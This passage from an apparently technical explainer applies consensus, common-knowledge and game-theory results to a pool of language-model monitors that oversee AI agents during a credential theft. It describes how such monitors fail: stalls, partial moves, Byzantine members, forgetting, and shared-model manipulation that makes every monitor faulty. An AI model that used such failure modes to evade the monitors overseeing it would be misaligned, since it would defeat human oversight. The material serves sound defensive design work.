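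Because gossip chooses recipients at random, a member may wait a long time for the alert, and may never receive it if the others stop repeating it after a fixed number of rounds. Designers can reduce this risk by having members regularly compare their stored alerts with those of a random partner. Even then, a member usually cannot tell when all the others have the alert. Gossip therefore works well for blocking a credential on many machines, where each block helps by itself, but poorly for an action that members must take together. It also spreads false alerts as efficiently as true ones.

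### Agreement by quorum

The monitors may also disagree about the response. Monitor 1 might propose a move to the backup while monitor 2 proposes a pause. Computer scientists call the problem of settling on one proposal consensus. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) gives its main conditions for members that can crash. Members that decide and have not crashed must all choose the same value, and at least one member must have started with that value. Every member must eventually decide or crash. In the simultaneous version, all members that have not crashed must also decide in the same round.

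A common solution uses a quorum, a number of members whose agreement is enough for a decision. In a pool of five, this is usually three. A protocol such as Leslie Lamport's Paxos works roughly as follows:

1. One monitor acts as leader. It picks a number higher than any it has seen and asks the others to ignore leaders with lower numbers. Each monitor that agrees reports the last proposal it accepted, if any.
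2. Once three monitors, including the leader, have agreed, the leader makes a proposal. If any of them reported an earlier proposal, it must repeat the one with the highest number.
3. Each monitor accepts the proposal unless it has meanwhile agreed to follow a leader with a higher number.
4. Once three monitors have accepted, the decision is final, and the leader announces it.
5. If no decision arrives before a timeout, another monitor starts again as leader with a higher number.

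Any two groups of three among five monitors share at least one member. A later leader therefore learns of any proposal that three monitors have already accepted, and cannot replace it. Lost messages, delays and crashes may prevent a decision, but they cannot lead to two different decisions, as long as monitors record their promises and accepted proposals in storage that survives a crash.

A quorum can decide to move to the backup before every monitor knows of the decision. When monitors 1, 2 and 3 have agreed to move, monitors 4 and 5 may not have heard. The operator can prevent a split by having agents pause before they restart on the backup. Each monitor lets its agents write to the original database only while they hold a ten-second permission, which three monitors must renew. A monitor that accepts the move stops renewing permissions. Ten seconds after three monitors have accepted, all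 permissions have run out, and the monitors that know of the decision can start their agents on the backup. Agents whose monitors missed the decision stay paused. This method doesn't depend on messages arriving, but it does require clocks that run at nearly the same speed, with a small safety margin for the difference.

### Why a decision may never come

Liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no protocol can guarantee both agreement and liveness in an asynchronous network if even one member may crash. Their result assumes that every message arrives, but with no limit on the delay, and that the protocol makes no random choices.

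Call the group undecided if both "move" and "stay" are still possible outcomes. The proof has three main steps:

1. The group can start out undecided. Take the starting positions from "everyone prefers to stay" to "everyone prefers to move", changing one monitor's preference at a time. If each position allowed only one outcome, changing a single monitor's preference would flip it at some step. But that monitor might crash before sending anything, and the others could not then tell the two positions apart.
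2. For any message still waiting in an undecided group, the network can deliver it, perhaps after some others, and leave the group undecided. Otherwise, everything would at some moment depend on one monitor's next step. The others could not wait for that monitor, which might have crashed, and could not safely decide without it.
3. Repeating this for each waiting message gives a run in which every message arrives, nobody crashes and nobody ever decides.

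Such a run needs extremely unlucky timing. Randomized protocols can reach a decision with probability 1, and Paxos normally decides once the network is stable and a single leader remains. A real pool is unlikely to stall forever, but it may well stall during an attack or an overload, when a decision is most urgent. A default pause limits the damage because each monitor can stop its own agents if no decision arrives by a deadline.

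The difficulty is that a slow monitor looks the same as a crashed one. A failure detector is a module that guesses which monitors have crashed. Typically, each monitor sends regular signals, and the detector suspects any monitor whose signals stop. If a suspected monitor turns out to be alive, the detector removes it from the list of suspects and waits longer for signals next time.

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg, who introduced the concept in the 1990s, showed that consensus is possible even if these guesses are wrong many times, provided that channels are reliable, a majority of members keep working, and the detectors have two properties. Every working member must eventually suspect every crashed member permanently, and there must be at least one working member that, from some time on, no other working member suspects. A wrong guess may replace a working leader and delay consensus, but it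 doesn't cause disagreement. But no program can guarantee these properties in a fully asynchronous network, so the detectors depend on the network behaving predictably at some point.

Detecting failed language-model monitors is harder. A monitor reading a long log may be silent for a minute and appear to have failed. Another may keep sending signals from a small background program after the model itself has stopped reading logs. A detector would be more informative if it checked whether the monitor had processed a recent log entry.

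### Monitors that send false messages

A Byzantine monitor can make others disagree by sending them different messages. Suppose monitor 1 tells monitor 2 to move and monitor 3 to stay. When monitors 2 and 3 exchange the orders they received, monitor 3 cannot tell whether monitor 1 sent conflicting orders or monitor 2 is lying about its own.

In general, without signatures, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. A group of four or five monitors can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, but tolerating two requires at least seven monitors. This limit holds even on a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time.

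Unforgeable digital signatures would help monitor 3, because monitor 2 could show it the signed order. On a synchronous network, signatures allow a group of fewer than 3f + 1 members to agree on what one of them sent. If the network has no known time limit for delivery, the minimum remains 3f + 1 even with signatures.

These numbers apply only if at most f members fail, whatever the cause. If all five monitors use the same model and one text can manipulate that model, f could be five. Agreement also doesn't show whether an alert is true.

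### Common knowledge despite crashes

Crashes do less damage to common knowledge than lost messages do. Dwork and Moses (1986), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, studied what becomes common knowledge when up to f members can crash but the network is otherwise reliable. In each synchronised round, everyone sends messages, and all messages between working members arrive before the round ends. A member may still reach some of the others in the round when it crashes, but it sends nothing afterwards.

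A few crashes can hide an alert from some monitors for several rounds. Suppose monitor 1 detects the theft, reaches only monitor 2 and crashes. In the next round, monitor 2 reaches only monitor 3 and crashes. Monitors 4 and 5 still don't know about the theft. If at most two monitors can crash, no more crashes are possible, so monitor 3's message reaches both of them in the third round.

With up to f crashes, the worst case thus takes f + 1 rounds. *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* notes that no solution can do better in the worst case, even when members fail in other ways. There is a small exception when nearly all members might crash. Alpturer and colleagues show that members who pass on the set of values they have heard can decide simultaneously after the smaller of f + 1 and n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of members.

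After a clean round, in which nobody discovers a new failure, all working members have the same relevant information. They still can't act on it together, because some of them may not know that the round was clean. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) describes how the protocol of Dwork and Moses deals with this:

1. In each round, every member broadcasts which failures it has newly discovered and whether it knows of a member that started with the value 0. For monitors, 0 could stand for "I have detected a theft".
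2. Each member estimates how many failures were wasted. A failure is wasted if it wasn't needed to delay a clean round.
3. The members wait until it is common knowledge that a clean round has taken place. With W wasted failures, this happens after f + 1 − W rounds.
4. They all decide in the same way at that time.

Delaying a clean round takes at least one new failure per round, so if the members have discovered three failures after one round, two of them were wasted. With f = 3, the survivors can then decide after two rounds, whereas they need four if nobody crashes. More crashes can lead to an earlier decision because common knowledge depends on what the members consider possible, and once they have seen all three crashes, they no longer have to allow for hidden ones.

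Dwork and Moses prove that no other protocol for simultaneous agreement decides sooner than theirs in any run. Members can often decide earlier if they don't have to decide simultaneously. *Unbeatable Consensus* (Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses, 2014) derives protocols for this version that no other protocol can improve on in some runs without being slower in others. Requiring simultaneity adds the most delay in runs without crashes, where two rounds can otherwise be enough, however large f is.

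Alpturer and colleagues found that storing the number of missing messages in every round does not allow an earlier simultaneous decision than storing only the latest count. They also propose SendWaste, a protocol in which members send an estimate of the waste instead of a list of failed members. Members using it decide at most one round later than with Dwork and Moses's protocol, but its messages and memory do not grow with the number of members. This could suit monitors with limited context, because one number takes up far less room than a growing list.

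Members that lose outgoing messages without crashing may not know that they are faulty. Van der Meyden explains that a weaker condition is then enough: each member needs to know only that if it is working correctly, φ is true. He also gives an example in which a member that discovers its own fault can help the others by continuing to take part as usual.

Monitors can rely on these results only if their network is much more reliable than the one in the coordinated attack problem. If a link between two working monitors loses a message, the monitors may wrongly count a crash and decide at different times. The designer must also know f in advance, because the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, four monitors crash in a system designed to tolerate three.

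### Whether working systems need common knowledge

Halpern and Moses argue that systems in which databases commit transactions or computers agree on leaders achieve a weaker goal than common knowledge. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that common knowledge is irrelevant in practice because such systems work every day, usually without their designers thinking about it. A database, for example, may finish recording a transaction at slightly different times at different sites. Its designers accept that the sites will show inconsistent histories for a short period.

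A second reply, from Fagin and colleagues, is that a model that measures time in minutes can treat events a few milliseconds apart as simultaneous, so members can have common knowledge in the model. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system has to achieve. In their version of the muddy children puzzle, each child needs 8 to 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says. The children still give the right answers, so the simpler model is good enough. It would not be good enough if they also had to answer at exactly the same instant.

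Halpern and Moses also describe systems whose members act as if they had common knowledge and never encounter evidence to the contrary. They call this internal knowledge consistency and argue that acting this way is safe under reasonable conditions.

Monitors need more than the absence of contrary evidence. Monitors 1 and 4 could each believe that the whole pool had moved while their agents wrote to different databases. The records would then diverge, and neither monitor might receive a message that revealed the mistake. The engineer is right that most responses don't need common knowledge, but someone still has to determine how long the pool can tolerate a split and whether the network can keep it that short.

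## Game-theory models of acting on a warning that may not have arrived

Monitor 1 cannot be certain that its alert got through, but it could still move its agents whenever the likely benefit outweighs the risk of moving alone. In the best-known game-theory model of such decisions, two players who both know about a danger never act on it, however many messages they exchange.

### The electronic mail game

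Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) turned the coordinated attack problem into a game with payoffs. The version below uses the simpler payoffs from Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) and replaces the generals with two monitors.

A theft has occurred with probability 1/2, and only monitor 1 can see whether it has. If it has, monitor 1's computer automatically sends an alert to monitor 2's computer. Each computer then automatically acknowledges every message it receives, including acknowledgements. The network drops each message with probability e, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each monitor then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to move its agents to the backup.

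| Monitor's choice | Payoff if the other moves | Payoff if the other stays |
|---|---|---|
| Move after a theft | M | −L |
| Move without a theft | −L | −L |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

M is the benefit of a joint move and L is the harm from moving alone, with L greater than M. If the theft were common knowledge, the monitors could both move, and neither would gain by staying behind. With messages that may get lost, they both stay in every case:

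1. If monitor 1 sees no theft, moving costs it L whatever monitor 2 does, so it stays.
2. If monitor 2 receives no alert, there was either no theft, with probability 1/(1 + e), or a lost alert, with probability e/(1 + e). At e = 0.1 these are 0.909 and 0.091. Moving would probably cost L and could gain at most M, so monitor 2 stays.
3. Suppose monitor 1 has sent an alert and received no reply. The network dropped either the alert, which has probability e, or the reply, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that it dropped the alert is therefore e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), or 0.526 at e = 0.1. In that case monitor 2 stays, by step 2. Even if monitor 2 moves in the other case, monitor 1 can expect only ((1 − e)M − L)/(2 − e) from moving. This is negative because L is greater than M, so monitor 1 stays.
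4. Suppose monitor 2 has replied to the alert and heard nothing more. The probability that its reply got lost is again 1/(2 − e), and in that case monitor 1 stays, by step 3. Monitor 2 therefore stays too.
5. The same calculation applies to every later message.

Suppose that during a theft each monitor gains M = 1 if both move, a monitor that moves alone loses L = 2, and each message is lost with probability e = 0.1. A monitor whose last message got no answer can then expect at most −0.58 from moving. The monitors never move, even though both know about the theft in 90% of thefts and at least ten messages arrive in 35% of them.

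A more reliable network doesn't help. When a reply is missing, the network has dropped either the message or the reply. The message is always slightly more likely to be the one lost, because the reply could get lost only if the message arrived. Even if the network drops just one message in a thousand, the probability that the original message got lost is still just over one half.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly, but never all at once. Five monitors that share alerts in overlapping groups of three could therefore have the same problem.

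### How the result depends on the cost of acting alone

Step 3 fails if M/L is greater than 1/(1 − e), which is about 1.11 at e = 0.1. Monitor 1 then gains by moving even without a reply, provided that monitor 2 moves whenever it has the alert. For example, with M = 2 and L = 1, its expected payoff from moving without a reply is 0.42. The monitors can then follow a rule in which monitor 1 moves when it sees a theft and monitor 2 moves when the alert arrives. Neither gains by breaking this rule if the other follows it. The operator still has to give them the rule, because neither gains by moving if the other always stays.

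The two responses to the stolen credential differ in L, the cost of a partial move. L is zero or close to it for revoking the credential, so monitor 1 should revoke it immediately. L can be large for the move to the backup. Suppose a joint move prevents $10,000 of damage (M) and a partial move costs $50,000 (L). The game then predicts that both monitors stay. If the operator reduces L to $5,000, for instance by having agents pause before they restart on the backup, M/L rises to 2 and the simple rule works.

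Suppose monitor 1 sends a single alert and monitor 2 cannot reply. With no missing reply to interpret, monitor 1 gives probability 1 − e to the alert having arrived. Its expected payoff from moving is (1 − e)M − eL, which at e = 0.1 is positive if L is less than 9M. Monitor 2 moves if it receives the alert, because it knows that monitor 1 is moving. With M = 1 and L = 2, removing acknowledgements raises monitor 1's expected payoff after a theft from 0 to 0.7. The decision to move should therefore not depend on acknowledgements.

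A mediator can help in a similar way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a version in which a mediator informs both players symmetrically. They can coordinate if the chance of a lost message is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. For example, if a mediator sends one alert to each monitor and the network drops each alert independently with probability e, a monitor that receives its alert assigns probability 1 − e to the other having received one. Moving is then worthwhile under the same condition as with a single alert and no reply.

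The game also assumes that a monitor loses nothing when it stays and the other moves alone. That seems wrong for monitors that serve the same operator, since the records are corrupted whichever monitor stays. Suppose instead that both monitors lose L after any partial move. With M = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.1, if monitor 2 moves whenever it has the alert, monitor 1's expected payoff when it has received no reply is −0.58 from moving and −0.95 from staying. Monitor 1 should move, so the simple rule works even though L is greater than M. An operator who penalises each monitor only for its own unnecessary moves recreates Rubinstein's problem.

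At e = 0.1, the simple rule still leads to a partial move in one in ten thefts, but the average outcome is better than if the monitors did nothing.

### Common p-belief

Players who have exchanged many messages behave quite differently from players with common knowledge, even though the two situations seem close. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a better way to measure closeness to common knowledge. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define a fact as common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

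Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent definition that avoids the infinite list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns probability at least p that it has occurred. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has occurred, and everyone assigns the fact probability at least p whenever that event occurs.

The value of p that the monitors need depends on the payoffs. If monitor 1 gives probability p to monitor 2 moving, its own expected payoff from moving is pM − (1 − p)L. This is at least zero when p is at least L/(M + L), which is 2/3 for M = 1 and L = 2. *Review on Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2018) gives a general theorem which implies that if the theft is common p-belief at this value of p, moving together can be an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither monitor gains by changing its choice alone. The theorem does not guarantee that the monitors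 choose this equilibrium.

The table applies this to monitors that have received the alert, at e = 0.1.

| Messages | Highest p for which the theft is common p-belief | Largest L for which the simple rule works |
|---|---|---|
| One alert, no reply possible | 0.9 | 9M |
| Automatic acknowledgements without limit | 0.474 | 0.9M |

With acknowledgements, the highest p is (1 − e)/(2 − e), the probability that a monitor gives to its last message having arrived. This is always below one half, so even a hundred successful messages don't help when L is greater than M. The single alert produces a higher degree of common p-belief because monitor 1 learns less. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives another example in which more information reduces common p-belief.

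Morris also warns that common p-belief is stronger than iterated p-belief, which requires each chain of beliefs, such as monitor 1 believing that monitor 2 believes the fact, to hold separately with probability at least p. In one of his examples, individual 2 gives probability 2/3 to individual 1 believing a fact and 2/3 to individual 1 believing that individual 2 believes it, but only 1/3 to both being true. For p = 0.6, the fact is iterated p-belief but not common p-belief. A monitor that checks its confidence in each chain separately can therefore overestimate how well the pool can coordinate.

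When p is small, common p-belief is much easier to achieve. Oyama reports a theorem by Kajii and Morris that if the probabilities required of a group's members add up to less than 1, a fact that is very likely beforehand is also very likely to be common p-belief, whatever messages the members exchange. Suppose there is a 99% chance that both monitors' latest checks show that the backup works. With p = 0.4 for each monitor, there is at least a 97% chance that this is common p-belief.

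In a group of five, each p must be below 0.2. If a joint move requires all five monitors, its benefit must therefore be more than four times the loss from an incomplete move. The theorem is also of little use for rare events such as thefts, because it requires the fact to be likely from the start.

### Randomised protocols

An operator can program monitors to randomize their decisions in a way that limits the chance that only some of them move, instead of letting them weigh payoffs. Computer scientists George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied this for a fixed number of rounds, R. In their model, an attacker chooses in advance which messages get lost but cannot read them. If any monitor objects, they must all stay. If none objects and every message arrives, they must all move. If none objects but some messages are lost, the monitors may disagree with probability at most ε.

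Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, describes a protocol that achieves ε = 1/R:

1. Every monitor starts at level 0 and sends everything it knows to all the others in each round. Its level rises to k + 1 when it learns that all the others have reached at least level k.
2. Monitor 1 draws a secret whole number between 1 and R, called the key, and includes it in its messages.
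3. After R rounds, a monitor moves if it knows the key, knows that nobody objects, and has reached a level at least as high as the key.

The monitors' levels never differ by more than one, so they can disagree only if the key equals the higher level. For example, suppose two monitors use ten rounds. All messages arrive in the first five rounds, only monitor 1's message arrives in the sixth, and none arrive after that. Monitor 1 ends at level 5 and monitor 2 at level 6.

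| Key | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Both move | 50% |
| 6 | Only monitor 2 moves | 10% |
| 7 to 10 | Both stay | 40% |

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) shows that these levels measure depth of knowledge. If φ is the fact that nobody objects, a monitor at level k knows Eᵏ⁻¹φ but not Eᵏφ. The random key therefore sets how many layers of knowledge the monitors need before they act. An attacker needs the key to tell where to interrupt the exchange, and with it can make some monitors act without the others every time, so the monitors should encrypt their messages.

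Varghese and Lynch proved that no protocol can have a chance of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this limit to 1/R, which the protocol above achieves. A monitor that has received nothing must stay, because another monitor may have objected. A monitor at level k cannot rule out that another has reached only level k − 1. Since the two monitors' chances of moving can differ by at most ε in any one run, each level adds at most ε to the chance of moving. After R rounds:

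chance of moving ≤ R × chance of disagreement.

With ten rounds and a limit of 0.1% on partial moves, the monitors can move at most 1% of the time, even when every message arrives. They can reach that maximum by drawing the key from the numbers 1 to 1,000. To move every time all messages arrive, they would need 1,000 rounds under the same limit, or more than half an hour at two seconds per round.

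These figures assume the worst possible pattern of losses. If a network drops messages at random and independently, sending the alert several times works far better, so the bound matters mainly when an attacker can interfere with the network. The bound is also much weaker if at least one of the two monitors' messages is sure to arrive in every round. For a model of this kind, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove only that the chance of disagreement is at least a constant times 3⁻ᴿ, which falls quickly as R grows.

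### Bounded reasoning, costly messages and human players

Rubinstein doubted that real people would fail to coordinate after a long exchange, because people don't reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki models this limited reasoning by capping the number of reasoning steps each player can take. A player with a limit of 0 acts without any strategy. Every other player believes its opponents have lower limits than its own and chooses the best response to them.

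With M = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.1 again, if monitors with limit 0 always move, a monitor with limit 1 moves whenever it knows about the theft. If monitor 1 has limit 2 and expects monitor 2 to have limit 1, it waits for a reply, because monitor 2 would stay if no alert reached it. If every monitor expects the other's limit to be exactly one below its own, the number of messages a monitor needs before moving keeps growing with its limit.

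The result changes if every monitor with a high limit believes the other monitor probably has a low one. Suppose each gives probability at least 2/3 to the other having a limit of 3 or less. Monitors with limits of 3 or less all move after some finite number of messages. Any monitor with a higher limit then needs only one more message to move, because it can expect the other to move with probability at least 2/3. Strzalecki proves a general version of this result, which still holds if a small share of players can reason without limit.

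Human players have shown both patterns. Strzalecki reports an experiment by Colin Camerer, published in 2003, in which people played a variant of the game. At first they coordinated after a certain number of messages, but as they repeated the game they needed more and more, until coordination became impossible. Strzalecki suggests that models of limited reasoning may describe people's first attempts, while standard game theory may better describe experienced players. He also notes that people behaved differently in experiments with similar coordination games, so the pattern is not settled.

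If AI monitors learn from experience in the same way, a successful first drill would be weak evidence that they will still coordinate after many drills. The monitors need separate tests, since a language model may reason differently from Strzalecki's players and Camerer's subjects.

Costly messages can also make coordination possible. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson considered them in *Coordinated Action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001). Suppose each message has a small cost and the monitors choose whether to send it. Monitor 1 plans to send one alert and move, and monitor 2 plans to move if the alert arrives. Monitor 2 then has no reason to reply, since monitor 1 will move anyway. Monitor 1 doesn't expect a reply, so it can't infer from silence whether the alert arrived. The plan works if (1 − e)M − eL is greater than the cost of the alert. However, *Faulty Communication*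 cautions that players may still fail to coordinate even when they choose whether to communicate.

### Games that continue indefinitely

A monitor pool must respond to many events over months, and each response can affect later ones. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) studies games in which several players with partial information try to satisfy a shared condition forever. For example, monitors might have to ensure that no two agents ever write to different copies of the database. The designer wants to know whether the players have a joint strategy that succeeds whatever happens around them.

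No algorithm can answer this question for every such game, even with only two players. The players may be uncertain about the current state of the game, about what the others know about it, and so on. If this uncertainty never disappears, the number of layers of knowledge that a strategy must account for can grow without limit.

Berwanger and Mathew prove that an algorithm can decide whether the players have a winning strategy if they keep regaining common knowledge of the current state, whatever happens in the game. The periods without common knowledge then have a maximum length, which limits how many layers of knowledge about knowledge matter. Checking whether a game meets this condition is relatively easy, but deciding whether a winning strategy exists can still take exponential time or more, so the method may be practical only for small models of a pool.

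An operator might meet the condition by pausing all agents every hour and restarting the monitors only after loading the same verified record into each one. Sending hourly messages would not be enough if the channel might lose them. The theorem also assumes that the players act in synchronised rounds and never forget what they have observed.

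## Logical models of agents with limited memory and reasoning depth

Most of the models so far assume that agents reason without limit and remember everything they have received. Real monitors are limited in both reasoning depth and memory, and these limits are separate. Suppose monitor 2 has acknowledged monitor 1's alert. If the acknowledgement has dropped out of monitor 1's context window, monitor 1 lacks memory, and better reasoning does not help. A larger context window would let monitor 1 keep the acknowledgement, but it could still lack the reasoning depth to work out what the acknowledgement implies about monitor 2.

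### Knowledge up to a limited depth

People also have limited reasoning depth. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) remark that most people soon lose track of a sentence about whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows about the Watergate burglary.

Arthaud and Rinard's logic assigns each agent a whole-number depth. The modal depth of a statement, written d(φ), is the largest number of "knows" operators nested inside one another. An agent knows a statement only if the agent's depth is at least the statement's modal depth.

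| Statement | Modal depth | Depth monitor 1 needs in order to know it |
|---|---|---|
| φ: the credential is stolen | 0 | 0 |
| K₂φ | 1 | 1 |
| K₂K₃φ | 2 | 2 |

Statements called depth atoms describe the agents' own limits. E₁² means that monitor 1 has depth exactly 2, and P₁² that it has depth at least 2. (This E has nothing to do with "everyone knows".) If K₁^∞φ stands for knowledge in the sense of the earlier sections, which ignores depth, and d is the modal depth of φ, the rule is

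K₁φ ≡ P₁ᵈ ∧ K₁^∞φ.

Agents can use depth atoms to reason about one another. For example, monitor 1 may know that monitor 2, if it has depth at least 1, knows that monitor 3 has the alert. An agent may be uncertain about other agents' depths and even its own.

If five monitors all have depth 2, they can reach E³φ at most, because E⁴φ requires each of them to know E³φ, which has modal depth 3. Better channels do not raise this limit. No group whose members have finite depth can know every statement in the infinite list that defines common knowledge.

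### Announcements that use up depth

In the extended version of the logic, hearing a public announcement reduces an agent's reasoning depth by the modal depth of the announcement. To know ψ after hearing φ, an agent must be able to know beforehand that announcing φ would make ψ true, and that statement has modal depth d(φ) + d(ψ). The alert "the credential is stolen" has depth 0, so hearing it leaves an agent's depth unchanged. The announcement "monitor 2 does not know about the theft" has depth 1, so a monitor with depth 2 has depth 1 left after hearing it.

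An agent without enough reasoning depth for an announcement does not take it in. The logic represents this with two copies of each possible situation, one where the announcement took place and one where it did not. Only agents with enough depth can tell the copies apart. If agents know their own depths, a shallow agent keeps what it knew about plain facts, but it may become less certain about what other agents know. For example, if it cannot tell what monitor 2 has just heard, it can no longer be sure what monitor 2 does not know.

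Arthaud and Rinard compare this with two simpler versions, each of which has a fault.

- Amnesia: The first version subtracts the cost from every agent's depth, even if the agent cannot afford it. A monitor with depth 0 that hears an announcement of depth 1 ends up at −1 and then knows nothing at all, not even that a true statement is true.
- Knowledge leakage: The second version charges only agents that are deep enough, but it does not copy the situations. Suppose monitor 1 knows about the theft and has depth 1, while monitor 2 has depth 2 and does not know. Someone announces that monitor 3 knows that monitor 4 knows about the theft. Monitor 2 learns of the theft from this. Monitor 1 is too shallow for the announcement, yet in this version it now knows that monitor 2 knows.

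An operator who checked a design with the leaky version would overestimate what shallow monitors know about the rest of the pool.

In the version with copies, splitting an announcement can change its effect. A monitor with depth 1 completely misses an announcement of depth 2, but given two announcements of depth 1 instead, it takes in the first and misses the second. Alerts should therefore keep plain facts and claims about who knows what in separate messages.

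### Depth in the muddy children puzzle

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are all muddy. In this version of the puzzle, they speak one after another. The father says that at least one child is muddy. Carol then says that she does not know whether she is muddy, and Bob says the same about himself. Each of these two answers has modal depth 1.

| Event | Combinations it rules out | Combinations left | Alice's depth afterwards, if she starts with 2 |
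|---|---|---|---|
| The father's statement | No child is muddy | 7 | 2 |
| Carol's answer | Only Carol is muddy | 6 | 1 |
| Bob's answer | The two in which Bob is muddy and Alice is clean | 4 | 0 |

Alice is muddy in all four remaining combinations, so she knows she is muddy. If she had started with depth 1, she would have missed Bob's answer and could not have ruled out being clean.

Alice's conclusion also depends on Bob's depth. She reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have used Carol's answer to work out that he was muddy. Carol needs only depth 0, but Bob would need depth 1 to make this inference. If he had depth 0, he would say that he did not know even if Alice were clean, so she would learn nothing from his answer.

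For k muddy children, Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child can solve the puzzle only if she has depth at least k − 1 and knows it. That depth is sufficient if she also knows that a second muddy child has depth at least k − 2 and knows it, that the second child knows the same of a third with k − 3, and so on. Their general lower bound doesn't require Bob to have any depth when k = 3, but the calculation above shows that he needs depth 1 in the case where Alice is clean. The k − 1 requirement also agrees with the earlier finding that three muddy children need E³m, since Alice must then know E²m, which has modal depth 2.

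A pool that relies on monitors drawing conclusions from each other's silence or uncertainty can fail when the operator replaces one of them with a cheaper model that reasons less deeply. If the operator replaces monitor 2, monitor 1 can no longer draw conclusions from monitor 2's silence or uncertainty, even if monitor 1 is unchanged and every message arrives.

Checking such designs by computer takes a lot of computation. In ordinary announcement logic, each announcement leaves the model the same size or smaller. When agents have depth limits, each announcement can make the model up to four times as large, so ten announcements could make it about a million times as large. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner's depth instead. Its algorithm searches for a sequence of actions that gives agents the required knowledge, using statements up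 to depth b. It finds a plan whenever one exists within that depth, so an operator can start with a small b and raise it gradually. Each extra level adds another exponential to the worst-case running time, which is a good reason to choose responses that need little nested knowledge.

### One bit can be enough for common knowledge

An agent with perfect recall has a local state that encodes everything it has observed. Once it knows a fact that will stay true, it never forgets that fact. A monitor with a finite local state cannot have perfect recall for long. If its state has ten bits, it has at most 1,024 possible states, so after enough messages some different histories must lead to the same state.

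Such a monitor can still take part in common knowledge, because it does not have to store the endless list of statements. Suppose all five monitors watch one display, and each stores one bit, which is 1 if the display has shown a theft alert and 0 otherwise. All the bits change at the moment the alert appears, and the display never shows a false alert.

1. Take any point where the alert has appeared. All five bits are 1.
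2. At every point that monitor 1 cannot distinguish from this one, its bit is also 1. The alert has therefore appeared there too, and again all five bits are 1.
3. The same is true of the next step, whichever monitor's uncertainty it follows.
4. No sequence of steps leads to a point without a theft, so the theft is common knowledge.

Let p be "the alert has appeared". Whenever p is true, everyone knows both φ and p, so p implies E(φ ∧ p), where E means "everyone knows". The fixed-point definition makes common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, the greatest solution of X ≡ E(φ ∧ X). Any statement X that implies E(φ ∧ X) therefore implies Cφ, so p implies Cφ. According to *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026), the same kind of definition works in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

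The monitors here do not need much reasoning depth either. The statement p has modal depth 0, so even a monitor with depth 0 can know it and follow an installed rule such as "if the alert has appeared, move to the backup". Such a monitor could not work out that monitor 2 knows that monitor 3 knows p, but the designer has already done that reasoning. The monitors have common knowledge in the sense of K^∞, which concerns the information in their states.

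### How forgetting destroys common knowledge

Now suppose that monitor 3's bit can return to 0, as when an alert drops out of a context window. If it does, Eφ fails, and so does Cφ. The other four monitors' bits are still 1, so nothing informs them of the change.

Common knowledge ends even earlier than this, for all five monitors at the first moment when any of them could have forgotten the alert, because it depends on what the monitors consider possible. Suppose they share an exact clock and store the alert with its time, 03:00. Each is certain to keep it for two hours but may lose it at any moment after that. The theft is common knowledge until 05:00. If all five still remember the alert at 05:01, Eφ holds. But monitor 1 cannot rule out that monitor 3 has forgotten, and a monitor 3 that had forgotten could not rule out that there was no theft, so E²φ fails and the theft is no longer common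 knowledge.

If there is no guaranteed retention time, the theft never becomes common knowledge, because monitor 3 might lose the alert immediately after reading it.

Without an exact shared clock, common knowledge can be neither gained nor lost after the start. Fagin and colleagues prove this by comparing only current local states, so the result also covers agents that forget. If any monitor forgets a fact at some time in a run, that fact was never common knowledge in that run, even if the operator loaded it into all five monitors at the start.

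Facts that hold in every possible run, such as a rule that the operator always installs, are an exception. By definition, agents know these facts whatever their local states contain. The definition is too broad in this case, because a monitor that has lost the text of the rule still counts as knowing it, even though it may be unable to follow it.

Forgetting does less harm when a task needs only a weaker kind of shared knowledge. The key change needs only eventual common knowledge, so each monitor can switch keys as soon as it reads the alert and then forget the alert. A timed move requires each monitor to remember the alert until the agreed time. Scheduling the move for the next full hour instead of two seconds later gives slow messages more time to arrive, but it also lengthens the period in which a monitor could forget the alert.

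A monitor may be able to recover a lost alert by consulting a log, which uses some of its resources. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) studies agents that reason perfectly but have limited budgets for buying information. In one example, three countries want to know a fact that only an expensive telescope can reveal. One has a budget of 15 units, and another has 10 and could build the telescope for 20. Neither can afford it alone, so they pay 10 each. The answer becomes common knowledge between them, while the third country learns only that the other two know it. Monitors could restore common knowledge of a forgotten alert through a similar joint query, but only if the answer reached all of them at once, as the model assumes.

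### Reliable transmission with one bit

Monitors also need memory to keep track of which alerts have arrived. In the sequence transmission problem, a sender must pass a series of items to a receiver over an unreliable channel. The receiver must record the items in order and without errors, and must eventually record every one.

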